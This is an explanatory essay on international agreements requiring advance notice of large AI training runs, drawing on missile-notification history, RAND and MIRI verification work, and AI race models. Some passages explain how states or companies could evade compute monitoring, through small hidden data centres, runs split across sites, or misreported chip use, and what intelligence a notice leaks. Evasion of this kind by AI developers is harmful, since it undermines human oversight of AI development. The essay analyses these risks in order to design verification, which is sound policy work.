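Satellites detect an unannounced missile launch within minutes, but a training run gives off no comparable signal. Monitors would have to infer a run from chips, electricity use, records and people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, divides verification into checking declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing. Undeclared computing could take place in a hidden data centre or in a known one whose operator misreports what the chips are doing.

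How easily a hidden data centre could be found depends heavily on its size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks a site with more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) is hard to hide because of its buildings and power use. It thinks intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These estimates are informed guesses rather than measured detection rates.

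An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, the same as the chips in the example. The table shows the institute's judgments and how long a hidden site would take to complete runs of two sizes, again at 40% utilisation.

| Chips at the hidden site | Could another state find it? | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very likely | 29 days | 3 days |
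| 10,000 | Probably | 289 days | 32 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 8 years | 318 days |
| 100 | Difficult | 79 years | 9 years |

With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a government that wanted to train in secret would have to use a site its rival could probably find, or wait years for the run to finish. Runs about a tenth that size would be much harder to detect, because 1,000 chips could finish one in less than a year.

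Large companies would have less need to hide a building, since they own huge data centres with legitimate work to do. Over 90 days, a site with 100,000 chips can perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so a third of its computing, if unaccounted for, would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. If a company could spread one run over ten such sites, monitors would have to account for about 97% of all the computing to rule it out. They would also need to be confident that the declared work was real.

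Baker and colleagues identify six methods that could help, and suggest using several together so that one can make up for another's weaknesses.

| Method | How it could expose an undeclared run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Devices on the network between chips | Monitors compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | New equipment that both sides must trust |
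| Sensors such as power meters | Monitors estimate the total computing and repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the run | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Answers contradict one another or the records | Staff may lie without detection |
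| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages or computer intrusions reveal the run | Uncertain results that outsiders cannot easily check |

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation, because governments already know how to run them. Their effectiveness is uncertain, though, and whistleblowing is much riskier in some countries than in others. Satellite images and public information could supplement all six methods, but Baker and colleagues consider them less robust.

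Rivals cannot yet rely on the technical methods. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the chip features, network devices and sensors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an earlier estimate that secure monitoring features on chips would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. In November 2025 the institute knew of no significant progress since then. Until such features exist, its proposed treaty would station inspectors in data centres, with continuing physical access to the chips, which goes far beyond anything in the 1988 agreement.

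The two governments could begin exchanging notices now. Each would have a fair chance of detecting a very large project that the other kept secret, but neither could be sure that the other had announced everything.

Monitors would also have to work quickly. Daley argues that a system gives no warning if it discovers a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. A run of 10^26 FLOP could begin and end between quarterly inspections of the records. He recommends checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and escalating penalties, such as more intrusive inspections or a suspension of market access.

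Technical methods cannot settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections gave each side a chance to spy. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley expects similar disputes over the size of secret training run that monitors must be able to detect, and how reliably and quickly they must detect it. Opponents could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify an agreement.

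He also warns that closer monitoring would expose more secrets, which could make a government less willing to accept it. But an agreement that requires only notice should need less monitoring than a cap, because failing to detect a rival's secret run would do less harm. The government would miss a warning under either agreement, and under a cap it would also have held back its own research while the rival went ahead.

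Joint technical work could start before the politicians agree. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of development and testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

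The 1988 agreement has needed no adjustment as missiles improved, because the range that defines an ICBM has not changed. A compute threshold becomes outdated much faster, because researchers keep finding better training methods and data, so developers need less computing to produce a model with the same abilities.

If a capability needs C FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs C ÷ g^t. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in two years. The table shows how the requirement falls at three different rates, which are assumptions for comparison.

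| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5 times | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

Suppose the two governments worry about a model that can break into power grids, and that developers need 10^26 FLOP to train one today. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would start missing such models almost at once, as the compute needed to train them falls. A threshold ten times lower would catch them for a little over two years if that compute falls by a factor of three each year, and for less than a year and a half if it falls by a factor of five.

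The governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would cover more ordinary runs, as well as smaller secret runs that are easier to hide. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in about a month. At known sites, monitors would have to detect gaps in the accounts about a ninth as large as before. Verification technology would have to improve just to keep the agreement as reliable as it was at the start.

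To deal with this, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty would set the cap low to leave a margin and restrict research into better training methods. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change a threshold at once, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A notice agreement could copy the margin and the quick procedure for changes, but restrictions on research would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to let both countries continue developing AI.

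How much a fixed threshold's ageing matters depends on what governments want to learn. If they mainly want to hear about each other's largest projects, the threshold will keep covering them as long as they keep growing, though it will also cover more and more smaller runs. It doesn't reliably identify a particular danger, such as hacking ability, because a small run may eventually produce it. Daley accepts monitoring training compute in the near term but expects an agreement to need different measures as the technology changes.

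### Releases and use inside the developer

A public release needs almost no verification, because foreign officials can try the model themselves. Advance notice would only give them extra time, but that might be useful. If a government learned a week early that a model was unusually good at finding software flaws, it could tell hospitals and power companies to install security updates.

A release notice could be shorter than a notice of a training run. It might list the developer, the planned week of release and the kind of access. A sensible agreement would require more warning before a company publishes a model's weights, because the company could not withdraw the model afterwards, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

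A developer's employees can use a new model for months without outsiders knowing, and they may already be using it to design the next one. A notice tied to public release would come only after this internal use. If staff began using a model in January and the company released it in June, a rival government relying on the notice would learn about the model five months late.

Notice of internal use would therefore need its own trigger. The staged plan refers to deployments above "agreed thresholds" but doesn't choose a measure. One possibility is the number of chips running the model, which would catch heavy use but miss a small team using it for an important task. Another is the first day anyone outside the training and testing teams uses the model. That date is easy to define, but another government could hardly confirm it without access to the developer's records. Even good hardware monitoring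 might not help much, since chips do similar calculations whether the user is a customer or an employee.

A notice could also report whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to complete specified tests and deal with any unmanageable risk before using a model on a large scale. The other government would then want proof that the results were genuine and came from the same model that the company went on to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats the authenticity of test results as a separate verification problem, alongside locating chips and ruling out large training runs.

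The United States and China have begun to discuss AI testing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the two governments intended to share good practice in evaluating new models before deployment, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). They could share these methods without revealing that any particular model exists.

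## What would a notice reveal to the other side?

A government that gives notice of a training run admits that a particular AI model exists, which it wouldn't have to do if it only compared testing methods with another government. The other side can also infer more than the notice states. Launch notices have the same drawback, though the 1988 agreement keeps it small.

### How a launch notice helps the other side watch

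Foreign intelligence officers have little time to collect data on a missile test because the flight ends within about half an hour. Some of the most interesting parts, such as the fall of the dummy warheads, may happen over remote ocean. A ship needs days to get there, and an aircraft can wait there for only a few hours. A country that knows the place and approximate date can send them at the right time and point its radars and satellites along the expected path, which specialists call cueing.

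Alberque and colleagues list "intelligence cueing" as a risk of the 1988 agreement and of the hazard notices that governments publish for ships and aircraft. They don't describe a case in which a country timed its intelligence collection to a launch notice, which would be hard to document because the agreement's notices are confidential and intelligence services seldom explain why a ship was in the area. The risk is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much it has harmed either government.

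A launch notice for a test over the ocean probably reveals little new information, because a public hazard notice usually appears first. It reveals much more when the missile lands on the launching country's own soil and no hazard notice is required. For a Soviet flight from the west of the country to Kamchatka, the 1988 agreement gave American intelligence collectors a date and a place they would otherwise have had to discover themselves.

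Hazard notices may also become more revealing. Alberque and colleagues suggest using AI to match all of them against known launches and build a model that predicts future launches. An intelligence service that did this well would get much of the benefit of cueing without receiving any launch notices.

The 1988 agreement, as published by the U.S. Department of State, limits what a notice reveals by allowing vague submarine locations and letting the sender choose the impact area. If the sender widened the impact circle in the earlier example from a radius of 100 kilometres to 500, it would cover 25 times as much ocean, and the captain of a foreign ship would find it hard to decide where to wait. The notice also leaves out the hour of launch, so the ship has to be ready for four days.

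These gaps are a bigger problem for the collector than for the warning crew, because the crew only has to recognise the missile as the one in the notice, while the collector needs a good view of it.

### The flight data that START shared

The START treaty of 1991 required much more openness, and its notices were meant to help the other side collect data from test flights. A notice of a test flight had to give the type of missile and the radio frequencies on which it would broadcast its telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits or records during flight. It also had to describe how the signal would carry the data, and whether the flight would use encryption or other means to conceal the data. With a few exceptions, each country had to give the other access to the data.

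According to Alberque and colleagues, the data covered the missile's speed, acceleration and orientation, how each stage performed and how the guidance system behaved. The data also covered the front section and the mechanism that releases the warheads.

An analyst could estimate how many warheads a missile released, and how heavy they were, by looking for jumps in acceleration. Suppose the release mechanism and its warheads weigh 2,000 kilograms, and a small engine pushes them with constant force. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so when the mechanism releases a 200-kilogram warhead, the same force pushes 1,800 kilograms and the acceleration rises by about 11%.

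START limited weapons, so each government had a reason to find out what the other's missiles could do. The 1988 agreement has no limits to check, so its notices can leave that information out.

Accounts differ on how much of the telemetry exchange New START kept. Alberque and colleagues write that the treaty did not carry over these provisions, which lapsed in December 2009. Other accounts describe a smaller exchange covering a few launches a year. Both may be right if Alberque and colleagues mean that the general duty to share test-flight data ended. New START expired in February 2026, so it no longer requires either country to share anything.

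### What China fears from notices

Alberque and colleagues write in their study's summary that Beijing has resisted a launch-notice agreement with Washington, "citing concerns over operational security and intelligence gathering". In the main text they are more cautious, writing only that China has avoided the subject "possibly" because notices would alert American intelligence collectors. Their account of China's wider worries about openness relies partly on unofficial dialogues and on conversations with people involved in talks among the five recognised nuclear powers. The worry about intelligence is therefore partly what Chinese participants have said in private and partly an inference.

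Many Chinese missiles travel on road vehicles and depend on movement and concealment to survive an attack. It is reasonable to infer that regular notices could show where and how often their crews practise. China's nuclear force has also been much smaller than the American and Russian ones, and Chinese policymakers have argued that the same openness would therefore expose more of it.

But China does send launch notices to Russia, under terms that keep them confidential and let it leave out a few launches. So it considers the intelligence risk acceptable in some cases, and its level of concern seems to depend on who receives the notice and on what terms.

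### Why a state that keeps its promises may still want secrecy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off. They find that the main obstacle is a "transparency-security trade-off". One state needs information to check that the other is complying, but the same information may help it win a war or an arms race.

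In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other could monitor it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring would expose secret arming. If τ is too low, cheating pays. As the first state opens up and τ rises, the monitoring state also learns about weaknesses, and at some point it would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if some value of τ satisfies both conditions:

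τ(needed to deter cheating) ≤ τ ≤ τ(highest level that is still safe)

Suppose inspections need a 70% chance of detecting cheating to deter it, but any inspections with more than a 50% chance would expose the inspected state to attack. Then no level of inspection works, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

Britain faced this problem between the world wars, when it objected to inspections because of its weakness, not because it was hiding weapons. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage that was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and the discovery would have given France reason to doubt that promise.

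A refusal to share information is easy to misread. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s largely because visits to his palaces and security offices could have helped his enemies overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons programmes. Similarly, a government might withhold the location of a training run to protect the site from sabotage, and its rival might conclude that the run was military.

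Coe and Vaynman also note that a voluntary report can let the reader infer things the sender meant to leave out. But their theory concerns limits on weapons, and a state has less to gain by breaking a duty that only requires notice, so a lower chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. For missile launches, satellites already do most of the checking without the other country's help. More recently, Vaynman has found that rivals who relied on informal understandings sometimes adopt lightly monitored agreements as a hedge during domestic political change. Such an agreement could suit Washington and Beijing for similar reasons, since they have so far exchanged only occasional voluntary launch notices.

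The technology matters too. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compare 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use and by their integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them.

Long-range missiles have been an easy case since the 1970s, because they look different from civilian space rockets and do only a few jobs. Drones and cyber weapons fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where an inspector would need close access to tell military from civilian use, and that access would expose much else. For example, an inspector checking that a civilian factory makes no armed drones might learn how it builds the power systems of its commercial ones. The inspector's government could pass those trade secrets to its own manufacturers.

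Their comparison covers complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components such as microprocessors, so it does not test AI training directly. A large data centre has features of both groups. Its buildings and power supply are easy to see, as Daley notes, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and an armed force. A notice that a very large run will start in April is therefore fairly close to a launch notice. A notice that also explained and proved what the model is for would be much closer to the dead zone.

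### What a rival could work out from one notice

The draft notice for an American training run gave its size and length as ranges. Suppose it had given exact figures, 5 × 10^26 FLOP over 145 days. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run lasts about 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, and an analyst in Beijing could calculate:

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 1.25 × 10^7 seconds = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The run needs about 100,000 chips, assuming the earlier chip speed and 40% utilisation. The computing would cost about $700 million at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. The notice includes neither the number of chips nor the budget.

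The estimate depends on guesses about the chips and on how exact the notice is. In the table, four months is 120 days and six months is 180 days.

| What the analyst knows | Assumed utilisation | Implied number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exact size and length | 40% | 100,000 |
| Exact size and length | 30% to 50% | 80,000 to 133,000 |
| 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, over four to six months | 40% | 48,000 to 241,000 |
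| 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, over exactly 145 days | 40% | 60,000 to 200,000 |

The ranges in the draft give the analyst an estimate whose high end is five times its low end. But the draft also required messages when the run starts and ends, so by September the analyst would know the run's exact length, and the high end would be only a little over three times the low end.

Other evidence could narrow the estimate further. Suppose satellite images and public records suggest that a data centre in the central United States draws 150 megawatts, and that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The site then has about 107,000 chips. Over 145 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the figure the size range was meant to hide. The analyst would still have to find the right site and assume that all its chips worked on this run.

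The start date is useful in a different way, because it would help the other side time a theft or sabotage. Before training begins, there is nothing from that run to steal, but by August the developer's computers would hold a nearly finished model. Spies could plan a theft for that month, and a saboteur could choose a moment when an interruption would do the most damage. Developers save copies of the model as they go, which limits the loss from a short interruption but gives a thief more copies to target.

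Naming the exact site would help the other side decide whom to recruit and which networks or power lines to study. It could also reveal which data centres do a government's most sensitive work. Naming the site of a commercial run would reveal little if the public already knew about the site.

The most sensitive entry would be one on expected capabilities, which the draft notice left out but Belfield wants developers to share with trusted actors. It would show what the developer believed its methods could achieve. If the developer predicted that a model would be very good at finding software flaws, the other government would know what to defend against and what was worth stealing. The prediction might also be wrong, so the sender could reveal its research plans without providing a reliable warning.

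### What a series of notices would add

Each new notice makes the earlier ones more informative. The table shows three invented runs by the same American company, again with exact figures.

| Start of run | Declared size in FLOP | Length | Implied FLOP per second | Equivalent number of the 2027 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | 4.0 × 10^19 | 100,000 |
| January 2028 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 150 days | 1.2 × 10^20 | 290,000 |
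| September 2028 | 4 × 10^27 | 130 days | 3.6 × 10^20 | 890,000 |

The figures for total speed show the computing power behind the company's largest runs growing almost ninefold in 17 months, or doubling about every five and a half months. These figures would hold even if the company were using fewer, faster chips by 2028. Beijing could use the growth rate to estimate how large the next run would be and when the company would need another data centre.

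It could also estimate release dates. The April 2027 run ends in early September. If the company releases the model in January 2028, four months later, an analyst might expect a similar delay next time. The January 2028 run is due to end in early June, which would suggest a release in October.

Delays would be informative too. If the message announcing the end of that run came 40 days late, Beijing would know that something had gone wrong. Similar delays at several American companies might suggest a shortage of electricity or a fault in a common type of chip. Daley warns that a series of reports, even very general ones, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine this evidence with information about power use, hiring, scientific papers and chip deliveries.

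A series of launch notices shows how often a country tests its missiles, but a rival with good satellites can count the launches anyway. It can't count AI training runs from orbit, so notices of those runs would add more to what it already knows.

### Who would bear the cost

The US government would receive Chinese notices in return for its own. An American company whose run appeared in a notice would receive nothing directly, and the notice might hurt its business. A competitor that learned the dates could try to hire away engineers before the run began, or rush out a rival model. Investors could estimate how much the company was spending. If the company had to report that training had stopped for more than 30 days, they might decide that the project was in trouble, and anybody who saw the message early could trade on it.

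For governments, the main risks are espionage, sabotage and the exposure of weakness. Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The sizes and lengths of Chinese runs would help American officials judge how many chips China had obtained despite the restrictions, and where to tighten them. Very few notices in a year might show that China was short of chips, much as an inspection would have shown that Britain was short of ammunition. Beijing might prefer to keep Washington uncertain about its supply.

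American notices would often reveal less new information, because companies there announce many of their data centres and the press reports on them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a more secretive state more, since less about it is already public. They found that American officials in the Cold War saw their country's openness as a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union could learn so much without any agreement. On that view, exchanging notices would help correct an imbalance that favours China, which is a reason for Washington to want the exchange and for Beijing to hesitate.

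### Better analysis and "filterability"

Daley accepts that better analysis can let a government check more while asking for less data, but thinks it can also expose more about the side being checked. Software that can find an undeclared run in power records can also find a laboratory's schedule in them. The government that supplies the records has to consider what its rival might infer from them years later, using better software.

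He expects this to set off a loop. Fear of spying leads a government to share less data, so its rival is less sure that the government is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand closer monitoring, which revives the fear of spying. A technically better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

No AI agreement exists on which to test this, and the history of missile inspections partly contradicts it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors be allowed to visit any site connected with intermediate-range missiles at any time. American officials later realised that they could not accept such visits to their own factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, a later round of talks produced a narrower plan that gave inspectors access to one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type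 without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The new procedures and a Soviet reassessment of what inspections would expose helped make the 1987 treaty possible. In this case a better instrument made agreement easier because its designers had limited what it could show.

Daley wants monitoring of AI chips to work similarly, and calls this requirement filterability. The system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else in the records. The monitored government should also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, without having to trust their promise to ignore the rest.

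Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot if monitors ask often enough. Suppose a device at a data centre reports once a day whether the site is carrying out a run above the threshold, but never gives the run's size or any detail of the model. If it reports yes for 60 days, no for 12 and yes for another 85, the monitors know when the run started and ended and how long it was interrupted. A monthly answer would hide the interruption, but monitors might not learn of an undeclared run until several weeks after it started. Daley therefore wants the designers to test what monitors could learn by repeating their questions and combining the answers with other data.

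According to Daley, researchers have shown a way to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited verification tasks. He considers it an open question whether the method would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government. Filtering also cannot stop intelligence agencies from using their own satellites and spies.

Filterability is also less useful for the notice itself. It can protect the records that monitors use to check a notice, but the sender wants the other government to read the notice's entries. The sender can protect those entries only by making them vaguer, restricting who sees them or leaving some events out.

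### Ways to reveal less, and what they cost

Size bands are the easiest to introduce. With bands a factor of ten wide, the April 2027 run would fall between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and both 2028 runs between 10^27 and 10^28. Beijing would see that the company had moved up a band but not that its third run was 2.7 times the size of its second. It would also find a declaration harder to check, because a band that wide is compatible with very different numbers of chips. The draft notice uses a narrower range as a compromise, but that range hides little from an analyst with a good estimate of a site's power supply.

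A rough location would hide a large data centre much less well than it hides a submarine. Leaving out the address would slow spies only slightly, though it would protect smaller sites more. It would also make it hard for monitors to match a declared run with a building and its electricity use. Governments could reveal the address only if a serious discrepancy arose, but they would need an agreed procedure for requesting it.

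Launch notices under both the 1988 and the Russia-China agreements are confidential, and the same rule would keep a company's training notice from investors and most competitors. The rival government would still receive the notice and might pass useful details to its own AI companies. Confidentiality would also make the notices less useful to everyone else. Hospitals and power companies could not prepare for a more capable model unless their government told them something about it, and independent researchers could not judge whether either side was sending its notices.

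Some of the information could go to a neutral body instead, such as the joint secretariat in Daley's example. Coe and Vaynman also consider outside monitors, who would report only whether a state was complying. They add that both governments would have to trust the monitors to report violations and to keep out spies. The United States reportedly used the work of United Nations inspectors in Iraq to gather intelligence.

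A neutral body is better suited to checking a limit than to passing on a warning, because Beijing would have no warning if the body kept the whole notice to itself. The body could tell Beijing the start window and size band while withholding the exact size, the address and the underlying records. Beijing would then know enough to expect the run, but it would have to trust the body that the withheld details were consistent with what it had been told.

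Allowing some runs to go unannounced, as the agreement between Russia and China does for launches, would weaken an AI agreement far more than a missile one. A country that tests 50 missiles a year and leaves two unannounced still announces 96% of them. If only eight training runs a year exceed the threshold, leaving two unannounced would hide a quarter of them, and those could easily be the two largest. A less damaging version would let a government skip the advance notice but require it to report the run within six months of its end. The rival would get no warning but would eventually learn how far the other side had got.

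## Would advance notice slow an AI race or speed it up?

Learning about a rival's progress can calm or alarm a government. A Russian crew that knows of a launch notice can treat the missile on its screens as an expected test. Chinese officials who received notice of an American training run would learn that the United States expected to have a stronger model within months. They might relax because the run was smaller than they had feared, or they might start a larger one of their own. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races and reached different conclusions about whether openness helps.

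### What two teams know about each other

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models a race to make the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

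A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. For two teams, the answer depends on what they know:

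| What the teams know | Safety level of the winner (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ ÷ 2e |
| Only their own capability | c ÷ (e + 1) |
| Both capabilities | Δ ÷ e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability |

The last formula comes from the second team's choice. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ ÷ e, so the leader sets s at Δ ÷ e. A leader with a small advantage therefore has to take large risks to stay ahead.

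The next table applies the formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2. Each entry is the chance of a disaster.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Neither known | Own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 0% | 85% | 90% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When each team knows both teams' capabilities, the risk disappears if one team is far ahead but rises greatly if two capable teams are close. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only if they are weak, so a team taking large risks wins only when both are weak. When capabilities vary widely, both teams are weak less often than they are close together. If the range of capabilities, µ, doubles to 4, the average risk is 8% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when they know both.

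Lower enmity can reverse the result. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they also know each other's. So secrecy does not always lower the risk in this model, though it often does for bitter rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they may need for an agreement.

The safest case, in which developers don't know even their own capabilities, is hard to reproduce today. "Racing to the Precipice" described AI researchers in 2013 as effectively in that position because nobody knew which methods would work. Developers can now forecast a good deal from the computing power and data they plan to use. Two governments that exchanged training notices would therefore move part of the way from knowing mainly about their own projects to knowing about both.

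### Adding luck to the race

In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let the weaker state win by luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here exp is the exponential function, and m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

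In their main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, cutting safety gains a state little, and a state that knows it is far behind has less reason to gamble. Openness may also do little harm when the race is very decisive. In the extreme case, where m is infinite, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% for the same µ and enmity, whether capabilities are public or private.

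Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with missiles. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up, though Soviet leaders had an obvious reason not to disclose how few missiles they had.

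Their contrasting case is Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched publicly in October 1957. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up once he could see that the Soviet Union was a close rival. The first American satellite launched four months after Sputnik. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because the authors chose them to fit, and national pride could explain the response to Sputnik just as well.

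If they are right, the effect of a notice agreement depends on the stage of the race. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and high near the end. Notices could therefore reduce danger for years, then increase it once both governments believe that one more large run will settle the race. Governments would also struggle to tell which stage they were in.

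Risk rises further in their model if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state then gains less from its own caution and spends less on safety.

### When rivals can respond to each other

States in both models choose a safety level only once, so neither can slow down, see whether the other does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this because they choose their speed, from 0 to 1, at every moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. They can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

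In one version, a firm's progress stays hidden for a period L, until it deploys the model. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. If g is one half and the firm hides its progress for nine months, it gains a lead equal to four and a half months of full-speed work.

The incentive to cheat in this way depends on how dangerous the technology is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms prefer racing, and no amount of openness will make them pace. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can last no matter how long progress stays hidden. Between those levels, pacing can last only if L is short enough.

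The table uses values from one of the paper's examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) and assumes the disaster rate is constant beyond the safe level. The units of time are abstract.

| Disaster rate beyond the safe level | Longest hidden period that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Advance notice would matter most in the middle rows of the table. In the invented example used earlier, an American run starts in April 2027 and leads to a release in January 2028, so notice before the start would let Beijing respond at least nine months sooner than if it waited for the release. Openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is also an equilibrium however long L is.

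But in an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can't restart, and its rival learns that it has stopped only after a random delay. If the news is too slow, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until a disaster happens. In the paper's example, this can happen when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time.

They then suppose that a firm isn't sure its rival would ever stop. In one case, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, the two might still stop at the same moment. Once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so they no longer stop together. Stopping becomes attractive again only when the delay falls below about 0.6, because a firm that stops first can then expect a willing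 rival to follow quickly. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make the firms less likely to stop.

In this model, a country's restraint depends on learning that its rival has stopped, but the rival would issue a training notice only when it was about to start. Beijing would have to treat the absence of American notices as evidence of a pause, which it could do only if it had a fair chance of detecting an unannounced run.

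The one-shot models and these newer ones are thus more compatible than they seem. Information about a close rival encourages recklessness if the only possible response is to go faster, but it can support restraint if both sides already want to slow down and need to know whether the other is doing so.

Notices would not change much of the incentive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates that incentive into impatience, the harm a disaster would do to others, and the contest with rivals. A notice would mainly affect the contest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states decide whether to race or pause based on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled AI, and the uncertainty of the technology. A notice could correct a state's mistaken belief about the gap, but the states would learn little from it about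 the cost of losing control.

### Exaggerated fears and the 2026 calls for pacing

Mistaken fears have driven dangerous work before. Albert Einstein urged Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, but later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known Germany would fail to build one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so a country that wrongly believes a rival is racing can make that belief true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes such mistaken beliefs harder to correct. A series of notices showing ordinary commercial runs could weaken this cycle, but a notice of a run ten times larger than any before would probably strengthen it.

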